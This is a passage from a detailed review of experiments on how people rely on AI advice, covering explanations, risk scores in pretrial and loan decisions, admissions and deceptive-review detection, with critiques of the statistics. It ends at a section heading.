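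This explains why AI advice helped less on books, but not why explanations helped people to catch the AI's errors. People may be able to use an explanation only when they could have judged the case without it. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, and the book reviews were easier. The benefit of explanations on the book reviews could also be due to chance.

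### Schmidt and Biessmann's film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann studied whether some people are more easily swayed by an AI than others. They call excessive trust in an AI "algorithmic bias", a term that more often means unfairness in an algorithm's output. They randomly assigned participants to different levels of transparency and measured their existing attitudes to risk and ambiguity.

To measure them, they had participants choose repeatedly between a certain 25 cents and a lottery with a prize of between 25 cents and $6.25. In half of the choices, participants knew the odds of winning (25%, 50% or 75%), which makes the choice one of risk. In the other half, the researchers hid 24%, 50% or 74% of the information about the odds, which makes it one of ambiguity. They then fitted this formula to each person's choices:

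Subjective value = (p − β × A ÷ 2) × v^α

Here p is the chance of winning, A is the share of the odds that is hidden, and v is the prize. A person with α below 1 is risk-averse, and a person with β above 0 dislikes ambiguity. For example, a lottery might offer a 50% chance of winning $2.50, with half of the odds hidden. For someone with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the lottery is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 2.5^0.8 = 0.83 and the certain 25 cents is worth 0.25^0.8 = 0.33, so this person would probably play. The fitted formula predicted 83.5% of the choices correctly. Under this formula, 148 of the 248 participants were risk-averse and 100 were risk-tolerant.

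Participants then judged the film reviews at one of three levels of transparency. The control group saw only the review. A second group also saw the AI's prediction, with the three most influential words highlighted, and a third group saw the AI's confidence as well.

Both groups with AI advice agreed with the AI significantly more often than the control group did (p < 0.001), but they were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they gave its wrong answer significantly more often (p < 0.001), and so were correct less often, since the task had only two options. When the AI was right, the advice made no significant difference. Schmidt and Biessmann show the agreement rates only in charts, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than its significance.

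The effect also depended on how uncertain the AI's prediction was. Schmidt and Biessmann divided the reviews in half by the prediction's entropy, which is highest when the AI gives both answers a probability of 50%. AI advice lowered people's accuracy on the uncertain half (p = 0.018) and raised it on the other half (p < 0.001). The evidence for the first result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the chi-square test they used treats all decisions as independent, even though each person made 25 in each half. If each person's decisions had a correlation of only 0.05 with each other, the variance of a group's average would be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large as the test assumes.

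Schmidt and Biessmann mainly conclude that risk-averse people are more susceptible to overreliance. Advice raised agreement with the AI more among risk-averse participants (p < 0.001) than among risk-tolerant ones (p = 0.003). It is unclear whether the second p-value compares the two groups or tests the effect of advice within the risk-tolerant group. If it tests the effect within that group, advice significantly affected both groups, and the paper contains no test of the difference between them. Attitude to ambiguity had no significant effect, but only 21 people were both risk-tolerant and averse to ambiguity, too few to detect one.

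### Did the explanations cause the overreliance?

Neither experiment gives strong evidence that they did. Schmidt and Biessmann's result for wrong predictions is highly significant, but their control group saw no prediction at all. The other two groups saw the prediction and the highlights together, so the wrong predictions alone might have had the same effect. The groups with and without confidence scores can be compared cleanly. The AI's influence was strongest without the scores, but the paper reports no test of that difference.

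Bansal and colleagues' design can isolate the effect of explanations, since the confidence-only group saw the same advice. But they report significance tests only for overall accuracy, not for the differences on cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones that matter for overreliance.

These differences are also hard to detect. With 100 people in each condition and eight errors per person, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 3.6 points, under the earlier assumptions about how much people vary. A difference would have to exceed about 7 points to be significant, so the 5% improvement on book reviews could easily be chance. The harm from explanations on beer reviews and law school questions would also have to exceed about 7 points to be more than suggestive.

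Explanations seemed to increase acceptance of wrong advice in the pilot, on beer reviews and on the law school test, which is some evidence that the effect holds across tasks. But the pilot also used beer reviews, so these results cover only two kinds of task, and explanations seemed to have the opposite effect on book reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school test data with their own framework. They found that explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, or the loss from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

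A newer experiment suggests that the quality of the explanations matters. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students advice from ChatGPT-5 on ten law school test questions each, selected so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group also read the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, and another read ChatGPT-5's own explanations.

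| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right advice | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice and more likely to find the right answer when the advice was wrong. The group that saw them was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (p < 0.001), and was the only one to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, which may have helped people compare the AI's answer with the alternatives.

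The human-written explanations also seemed to help when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues had observed. But each group had only 20 students, who made 80 decisions with wrong advice in total, so the gap between 27.5% and 36.2% amounts to seven decisions. The third column understates how often students resisted bad advice, because each question had more than two options and a student could reject the AI's answer but still choose a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for the differences in overall accuracy and the differences in accuracy when the AI was wrong. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves uncertain whether the differences when the AI was wrong are statistically significant.

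## What did the studies of pretrial release, loans and admissions find?

Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will miss a court date, so Green and Chen asked participants for probabilities in both of their 2019 studies. In *Disparate Interactions*, each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, the chance that each defendant would commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, each participant made 40 estimates, either of the same chance or of the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. The researchers knew every outcome because they used only defendants whom courts had released and loans that Lending Club, an online lender, had issued.

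Some participants saw only the profile, and others also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model. The pretrial profiles listed the five facts the model used (age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and missed court dates) plus race and gender, which it did not use. The loan profiles listed only the seven facts the loan model used, such as income, credit score and interest rate, so participants had no information about a borrower that the model lacked.

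### Measuring accuracy and influence

Liu and colleagues and Wang and Yin used recidivism tasks with yes-or-no answers, so they could count wrong recommendations. Green and Chen instead rewarded participants according to the Brier score, 1 − (prediction − outcome)², in which a bad outcome counts as 1.

This reward gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a participant thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms of release. Answering 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Answering 50% earns 0.75 either way, and answering 0% earns 0.70 on average.

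The score's influence, their variant of the weight of advice, has this formula:

Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 52% on average, the influence is (52 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.6.

### Better with the score, but worse than the score

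In *Disparate Interactions*, participants without the score earned an average reward of 0.756, and those with it earned 0.786. Copying the score would have earned 0.807, so seeing it gave people about 59% of the improvement they would have had by copying it. Of those who saw the score, 24% did better than it on their own 25 defendants and 64% did worse.

The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement, but less than would have maximised their reward. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the score completely earned the most (0.81) and the nine who ignored it earned the least (0.77).

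The later study compared six conditions:

- Baseline: the profile alone.
- Risk score: the profile and the score.
- Default: the same, with the score already filled in as the answer.
- Update: an estimate without the score, then a second estimate with it.
- Explanation: the score and the facts that had raised or lowered it most.
- Feedback: the score, and after each estimate, what the person had actually done.

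The table shows average rewards. Default and Explanation beat the baseline but did not differ significantly from showing only the score. The last row is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in the cases, which was 32.3% for defendants and 26% for loans.

| Condition | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Update | 0.782 | 0.813 |
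| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The score alone, with no person | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Answering 30% for everybody would have been more accurate than the answers of participants who saw the risk score in the ordinary way. In the pretrial task, it would have been about as accurate as the best condition. People's attempts to tell cases apart therefore added little accuracy or even reduced it, and much of the score's benefit may have come from showing them roughly how common bad outcomes are.

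Feedback made predictions worse, which surprised the researchers. In the pretrial task with feedback, 43% of participants' first estimates matched the score, but only 26% of later ones did. After seeing whether the first defendant had broken the terms of release, many people began to answer 0% or 100%, which lowers the Brier reward, as the example above shows.

The Update condition was the best of the six, mostly because participants' first estimates, which they made before seeing the score for that case, were already better than those of the baseline group (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans). Participants had apparently learned from the scores on earlier cases. Seeing the score for the current case added only 0.010 for defendants and 0.014 for loans. In two-stage designs generally, a participant's first answer no longer measures only unaided judgement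 once that person has seen advice on a few cases.

### Judging accuracy and adjusting to it

Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. In *Disparate Interactions*, those who felt more confident did slightly worse (p = 0.019). In the later study, greater confidence did not go with better predictions in any of the ten combinations of task and condition in which people saw a score. Participants who rated the algorithm as more accurate also did not tend to have seen more accurate scores, and in three of the ten combinations the relationship was significantly negative.

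Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the score more when it was closer to the outcome. People did so in one combination of task and condition (loans with explanations). Six combinations showed no significant relationship, and in three, all in the pretrial task, people gave the score more weight when it was further from the outcome.

These tests were hard because participants could not know the outcome when they made an estimate. The loan participants also had no information of their own with which to correct the model. Even a sensible person might well have shown no relationship. Participants outside the Feedback condition never learned any outcomes, so the same applies to their ratings of the algorithm. The Feedback group did learn outcomes and so provides a fair test, but its ratings did not follow the score's accuracy either.

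*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023), a follow-up with nearly the same measures, found a more favourable result. Its 559 crowdworkers judged 30 defendants each. They again did worse than the model (0.74 against 0.80), and none of the four kinds of explanation made them more accurate than the score alone did. But in all five conditions with a score, the model had more influence on people who happened to see it perform well.

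The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Green and Chen compared single predictions, whereas the follow-up compared participants and left out the 17% whose influence fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The follow-up also found one explanation that helped when the model was wrong. It gave varied examples of how a defendant's profile would have to change for the model to reverse its prediction.

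### Race

In *Disparate Interactions*, the score's effect depended on the defendant's race. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for black defendants than for white ones (0.68 and 0.54, p = 0.02). The score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This small gap was significant when the researchers treated every estimate separately (p = 0.003), but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant (p = 0.076).

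Participants also went above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and below it for 29% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts in the profile. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more past arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of these on average. The model had already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

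The pattern was stronger in the later study. Where the score was higher than unaided estimates, its influence in the plain condition was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The Update condition reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the reduction could come from a difference in measurement, since influence in the Update condition is measured from each participant's own first estimate instead of the baseline group's average. But the racial gap in average deviation from the score, which doesn't depend on either starting point, was also much smaller (0.6 points in the Update condition against 2.3 in the plain condition), so the improvement is probably real.

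Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai found the opposite. In every condition, their participants' predictions were further below the model's score for black defendants than for white ones. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be racist and had corrected for it. The racial pattern thus seems to depend on what participants believe about algorithms.

### Do scores change how much risk matters?

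A judge has to estimate a defendant's risk and decide how much risk justifies jail. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes both judgements. They recruited 2,140 crowdworkers for a pretrial task and a task about government loans for home improvements. Avoiding risk competes with the defendant's liberty in the pretrial task and with helping poorer applicants in the loan task.

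The researchers had separate groups estimate risk and make decisions, because asking for an estimate before each decision would have made people think about risk whether or not they saw a score. A quarter of participants estimated risk for 40 cases, and the rest made 30 yes-or-no decisions. Half of each group saw the score. To compare decisions at equal levels of perceived risk, the researchers assumed that people who made decisions perceived the same risk, on average, as people who made estimates in the same condition.

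In the pretrial task, the score made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. Each 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% was 6.3 points less likely to be jailed, and one at 60% was 8.7 points more likely. According to the fitted formula, the score makes no difference at a perceived risk of about 42%. In simulations, this change lowered detention for both races, but more for white defendants, widening the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

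In the loan task, the score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates much more accurate, yet the share of applications rejected barely changed (22.1% without the score, 23.1% with it). Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more risk-averse. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. In their simulations, people would have rejected 14.9% of applicants if the score had only improved their estimates, and 23.2% when the increase in risk aversion was included.

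The loan result may have a simpler explanation. Participants who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same scale as the score, so they had good reason to move towards it. Participants who made loan decisions had no such bonus and did not answer on that scale. If many of them paid little attention to the score, their rejections would barely change. This would be counted as a new aversion to risk, because the analysis uses the other group's lower risk estimates for them. The design cannot show whether they became more averse to risk or paid little attention to the score. This problem affects the pretrial result less, because the score lowered average perceived risk there by only 1.6 points.

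Participants did not seem to notice any change. Those who saw a score while making decisions expressed less support for basing such decisions on risk than those who did not.

### Loan approval: too little reliance or too much?

In two experiments from Delft University of Technology, each loan application had a right answer, so it is possible to count how often participants relied on wrong advice. In both, participants decided on ten applications, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation, which was right for seven.

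He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they know how accurate it is. One group of their 281 participants saw only the AI's recommendations. A second group was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third was given both this figure and a comparison, such as to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast. Stating the accuracy made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Participants were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with the comparison added, so each group would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

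The researchers call this under-reliance and suggest that participants overestimated their own skill, which they relate to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to think they are good at it. But the study did not measure how well participants thought they were doing, and the choice of cases could also explain the result. The researchers deliberately included four applications that a simple statistical model got wrong, and in a pilot study 20 people working alone were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The profiles were misleading, and people may have rejected good advice because they believed them.

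The paper's figures also show a great deal of overreliance. Participants made about 4.8 mistakes in ten decisions, and 49.3% of these came from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. This means they accepted about 2.4 of the three wrong recommendations, or 79%. Their other mistakes came from rejecting about 2.4 of the seven right recommendations, or 35%. Overall, they agreed with the AI 69% of the time, and it was right 70% of the time, so by the test of Schoeffer and colleagues they relied on it about as often as they should have. Because people did so badly without the AI, participants would probably have made many of the mistakes they accepted from it anyway.

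In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared ways for people to question the AI about its recommendation, using 306 participants. One group had no explanations, another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and three got the same explanations through a chat window, including one in which GPT-4 answered free-form questions. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they were calculated by applying the same arithmetic to the published averages.

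| Study and condition | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all conditions | 52% | 69% | 79% | 35% |
| 2025, no explanations | 62% | 74% | 70% | 24% |
| 2025, dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 14% |
| 2025, chat with set questions | 67% | 89% | 87% | 10% |
| 2025, chat prompting people to recheck their reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 15% |
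| 2025, chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 93% | 13% |

People who saw explanations accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059). In the GPT-4 group, participants who had first given the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation kept their answer only 11% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw no explanations. The GPT-4 group was not rushing, since it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations. The researchers think that exploring the explanations gave people a false sense that they understood the system.

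AI-written commentary does not always have this effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analysis to an AI's predictions of income and recidivism and found no significant change in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether participants saw the analysis all at once or step by step.

### Admissions

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured "algorithmic sensitivity" in university admissions, which is the change in an applicant's chance of admission when officers see a higher score instead of a lower one. Overreliance on wrong advice cannot be measured in the usual way in admissions, because there is no correct answer to compare a decision with. A university may turn down a strong applicant for good reasons, such as the balance of subjects in the class.

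The researchers ran the experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, they trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score the officers would see. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and officers could use them to decide what to read first but never as a cut-off. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores, which were about two points apart on average.

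Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.21). If officers were following the scores, the effect should have grown steadily with the gap between them, but it did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that which model the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate is less precise than you might expect from the size of the experiment, because the university admitted so few people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an effect at the upper end would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

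Lee and colleagues also point out that admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, and take this to mean that the scores influenced decisions. The pattern doesn't establish that, since the models had learned to predict the university's past decisions and their scores would correlate with its new ones even if no officer had looked at them. Every application came with a score from one model or the other, so there was no comparison group to show whether having a score changed anything.

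## Does overreliance change when the same experiment uses a different task?

The studies of reviews, defendants and loans also differ in payment, feedback, how often the AI erred and whether participants answered before seeing its advice. Any of these could explain their different results. Two of the seven listed papers avoid this problem by running one design on more than one kind of task. Liu and colleagues used two sets of court data and a set of short biographies, and Wang and Yin used court data and a task about forests.

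### Cases outside the training data

Machine-learning researchers call cases that resemble an AI's training data "in-distribution" and cases that differ from it "out-of-distribution". Liu and colleagues expected people to catch more of the AI's mistakes on out-of-distribution cases, because a person may notice that a pattern no longer applies while the AI keeps using it.

To create out-of-distribution cases, they split each data set on an attribute that made sense to a person and left the AI less accurate on one side of the split. They rejected gender because it barely changed the AI's accuracy, and past arrests because too many defendants had the same number. They chose age for defendants and length for biographies. They trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 (in the pretrial data) or 26 (in the reoffending data) and on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants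 and shorter biographies were the out-of-distribution cases.

They chose the cut-offs to make the AI's accuracy fall as far as possible, and kept the one with the largest fall out of five random versions of the split. The drop is therefore bigger than a typical change in the cases would cause. The table shows how people without help and the AI did on the same cases. Random guessing would score 50% on the court tasks, where half the defendants had a bad outcome, and 20% on the biographies, which had five possible occupations.

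| Task and cases | People alone | AI alone | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations, in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| Pretrial violations, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
| Reoffending, in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| Reoffending, out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| Occupations, in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| Occupations, out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

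Younger defendants were harder to judge for both the AI and people. Short biographies were harder for the AI but easier for people, perhaps because they were more direct. So the out-of-distribution cases, though built the same way each time, were harder for participants in the court tasks and easier in the biography task.

On in-distribution cases, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone in every task and every condition (p < 0.001). On out-of-distribution cases, they still did worse than the AI on biographies but about as well as it on the court tasks. As the table shows, the gap between people and the AI also shrank on these cases for people who had no advice, mainly because the AI got worse. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that people used the advice better on out-of-distribution cases.

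### Agreement with the AI's wrong predictions

A better test is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong, and the tasks differed on this. In all six conditions of the pretrial task, people agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often on out-of-distribution cases (p < 0.001). In the reoffending task, this was true in three of the six. In the biography task, there was no significant difference in any condition where people saw AI predictions or explanations.

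Liu and colleagues suggest that people judging defendants can recognise the AI's more obvious mistakes, and that these are more common on out-of-distribution cases. But this can't explain the results of one of the six conditions, in which participants saw two practice cases and then judged 20 more without any AI. Their agreement with the AI's wrong predictions also fell on the younger defendants, even though they never saw those predictions. Their own errors overlapped less with the AI's errors on those cases.

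We can estimate how large this overlap was. For a task with two options,

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the rate of agreement with its right predictions and b is the rate of agreement with its wrong ones. On in-distribution pretrial cases, people did not agree with right predictions significantly more often than with wrong ones. If the two rates were equal, the unaided group's accuracy of 60.9% means that 0.684a + 0.316(1 − a) = 0.609, so a is about 0.80. By the usual formula, this group therefore had an overreliance rate of about 80% without seeing any advice. People and the AI probably both treated a record of missed court dates as a bad sign, and both went wrong on the defendants who had such a record but turned up.

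By the same formula, a participant who agrees equally often with right and wrong predictions on these cases gains 3.7 points of accuracy for every 10-point increase in agreement. Resisting the advice would therefore lower this participant's accuracy, and accepting every prediction would give the highest score, 68.4%.

In all three tasks, people who saw predictions during the 20 decisions agreed with the wrong ones more often than people who decided without them, though not every pair of conditions differed significantly. So overreliance appeared on both kinds of task, in the sense that wrong advice swayed people. Its size is harder to compare because the paper shows the rates only in charts.

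Seeing the AI's predictions made people significantly more accurate on biographies but made no significant difference on either court task. The size of the AI's lead over unaided people probably explains this. On long biographies, the AI was 20.6 points more accurate than they were, so following it more often helped a great deal. In the pretrial task, 5 more points of agreement with the AI would have added less than 2 points of accuracy.

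Liu and colleagues also report that crowdworkers overrode wrong predictions more often on biographies than on the court tasks, and note that people have stronger intuitions about occupations. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, because the biography task has five, so a person can make a different mistake from the AI's. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong options, unaided people would match 39% of the AI's errors on in-distribution pretrial cases but only 9% on long biographies, even though they were about equally accurate on both. The true figure for biographies is probably higher, because the researchers picked the five occupations that a classifier confused most, and people also find it hard to tell a surgeon from a physician.

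### Explanations that people can explore

Half of the conditions included interactive explanations. In the static version, colours marked the facts or words that had pushed the AI towards its answer. In the interactive version, participants could also change a defendant's age or record with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. A table listed the weight the AI gave to each fact or word. Liu and colleagues hoped this would expose faulty reasoning and help people reject wrong predictions.

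Interactive explanations were no better or worse for accuracy than static ones, and they did not lower agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations in both the practice and the main part agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, though not significantly more than those with static ones. Participants rated the AI's help as more useful when they could explore it, but only on the court tasks.

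Liu and colleagues asked participants in the court tasks which three facts had most influenced their decisions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often and past convictions less often, even though past convictions were among the three facts most strongly correlated with the outcome. In the reoffending task, they chose race and sex more often. The researchers worry that exploring an explanation may strengthen people's existing biases. They present this as preliminary, and race was one of the three strongest correlates in the reoffending data.

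Their pilot study suggests why the explanations did not help. Fifteen students thought aloud over video calls as they judged cases, and they tended to reject the AI's prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuitions. One rejected a prediction because it counted a drug offence, which the student considered minor, against the defendant. Another couldn't see why a violent offence made the AI expect a defendant to comply. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully, but participants found this difficult to work out. People who reject every explanation that surprises them will also reject correct predictions based on patterns they did not know about.

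The students were also more confident about biographies than about defendants. They thought a biography contained enough information to identify an occupation, but the court profiles left out much of what mattered.

### A task that people know and one that they don't

Wang and Yin chose two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting the main type of tree in an area, that differ in how much people know about them. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first. Both tasks had a two-stage design and included cases where the AI was confident and cases where it was not.

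A control group saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Four other groups each saw one of these:

- Feature importance: how much each fact matters to the AI's predictions in general.
- Feature contribution: how much each fact pushed this particular prediction up or down.
- Nearest neighbours: similar cases from the past.
- Counterfactuals: what would have to be different about the case for the prediction to change.

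Wang and Yin argue that a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the AI, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and help them calibrate their trust so that they accept its right predictions and reject its wrong ones. They tested understanding with questions at the end.

On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three. On the recidivism task, feature contribution achieved more of them than the other kinds of explanation did. Counterfactuals are thought to resemble the way people explain decisions, but they did not seem to improve the calibration of trust. This fits Liu and colleagues' disappointing results with sliders that let people build their own counterfactuals. Counterfactuals did help in the study by Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, where people saw several varied ones and the model was wrong.

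*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version of the work, reports three experiments and adds a more complex AI model. The pattern was the same, and feature contribution explanations still did better than the others on the task that people knew more about.

### Why knowledge might help

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. An explanation describes what the AI did, but people need some knowledge of their own to tell whether that was a mistake. They can check whether the AI used relevant information, and object if it used a defendant's race, for example. They can also check whether the information moved the prediction in the right direction. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend because of a good education.

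Someone who knows nothing about forests can't ask either question. If the explanation is that the AI answered "spruce or fir" because the land was high, they can't judge whether that makes sense. The explanation could still teach them something about where these trees grow, which the paper describes as another way explanations can help. But they would need to learn it from the cases they saw, and in a short experiment without feedback they couldn't tell the AI's good patterns from its bad ones.

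This account is weakened by the fact that people's intuitions can be wrong. The student who dismissed the drug offence rejected the AI's reasoning on intuition. Wang and Yin measured how much people thought they knew, but knowledge protects people from wrong advice only if it is accurate. Many people feel knowledgeable about crime even though it is hard to predict, and unaided participants in Liu and colleagues' reoffending task were right 60% of the time at best.

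How hard it is for lay people to predict reoffending also depends on the data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which lay people had been as accurate as statistical algorithms, and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. On three other data sets, the algorithms did better than people.

Wang and Yin treat recidivism prediction as the task that people know about, compared with identifying trees from data about the land. Liu and colleagues instead treat it as the task that people struggle with, compared with guessing an occupation from a biography.

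### Other experiments that changed the task

*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) tested the effect of knowledge by keeping the question the same and changing only how familiar the material was. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly classified images of handwritten numbers, some in a familiar script and some in Kannada, a script used in southern India. They were worse at this with the Kannada numbers (p < 0.0001) and less sure of their judgements.

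The effect was small, however. The correlation between the script and correct judgements was 0.11, which means accuracy differed by at most 11 percentage points if people judged similar numbers of images in each script. The researchers also ran this test after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. But the effect was in the same direction as Wang and Yin's, and differences in facts, outcomes or stakes cannot explain it.

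In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of large crowds and identified similar-looking animals with the help of machine-learning recommendations. They trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right without help. Neither knowing a lot about machine learning nor being told that the system was unsure prevented this.

Some effects of explanations also seem to carry over from one task to another. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, used the same design with images and with text. Inductive explanations, which reason from examples, led to overreliance in both tasks. The effects of the other two styles varied with the material and with how uncertain the AI was.

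### What two or three tasks cannot show

The recidivism and forest cover tasks differ in how much people know about the subject, but also in the number and kind of facts shown, how hard the cases are, how much the outcome matters and whether participants have moral views about it. Because Wang and Yin used only one task of each kind, their design cannot rule out these other causes. Knowledge is still a reasonable guess, and the handwriting experiment makes it more plausible.

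Recruiting more people does not solve this. Suppose that the effect of an explanation varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. The difference between two tasks chosen at random would then have a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points, however many people took part. With k tasks of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

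Standard error = 10 × √(2 ÷ k)

Bringing this down to 5 points would take eight familiar and eight unfamiliar tasks. The 10 points are hypothetical, but the studies give some idea of how much tasks vary. Liu and colleagues used two very similar court data sets, yet the fall in agreement with wrong predictions was statistically significant in all six conditions for one and in only three for the other.

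Comparing the tasks by counting which effects were significant can also mislead. Wang and Yin had 782 participants for recidivism and 561 for forest cover. If they split each sample equally among the five groups, each group had about 156 people for recidivism and 112 for forest cover, so the margins of error would be about 18% wider on the forest task, other things being equal. An explanation with the same effect on both tasks would be more likely to reach significance on recidivism. To show that the effect depends on the task, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

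*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses Bansal and colleagues' sentiment study and an experiment on deceptive texts, and finds that the tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can improve people's performance. The paper recommends first running a pilot study without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply what people are missing.

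## What happens when people judge whether a text is deceptive or false?

Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people do little better than guessing. They used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. Participants working alone were right on 51.1% of reviews, while the AI, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, was right on 87%. Earlier research had found that fake reviews contain less about the layout of a place and fewer sensory and concrete words. A model can detect this pattern by counting words, but readers rarely notice it.

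### Levels of help

Before judging their 20 reviews, participants practised on three and saw the answers. Each was in one of nine conditions.

In three of the conditions, participants saw an explanation but not the AI's answer. One group saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in a single colour, another saw those words as a heatmap with darker shades for larger weights, and the third saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. The colours did not show which answer a word supported. Both kinds of highlighting raised accuracy slightly but statistically significantly, while the similar reviews did not. The practice reviews may have caused some of this gain. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were highlighted many times in a fake practice review, and then looked for those words in the other reviews.

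Accuracy rose much more when participants saw the AI's answer.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who read that the AI was 87% accurate also finished fastest, in 8.3 minutes on average, compared with about 11 minutes across all nine conditions. They may have stopped reading the reviews closely, and the pay gave them little reason not to. They earned a dollar plus 2 cents for each right answer, so accepting every prediction would have paid about $1.35 and guessing about $1.20.

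### Random highlights

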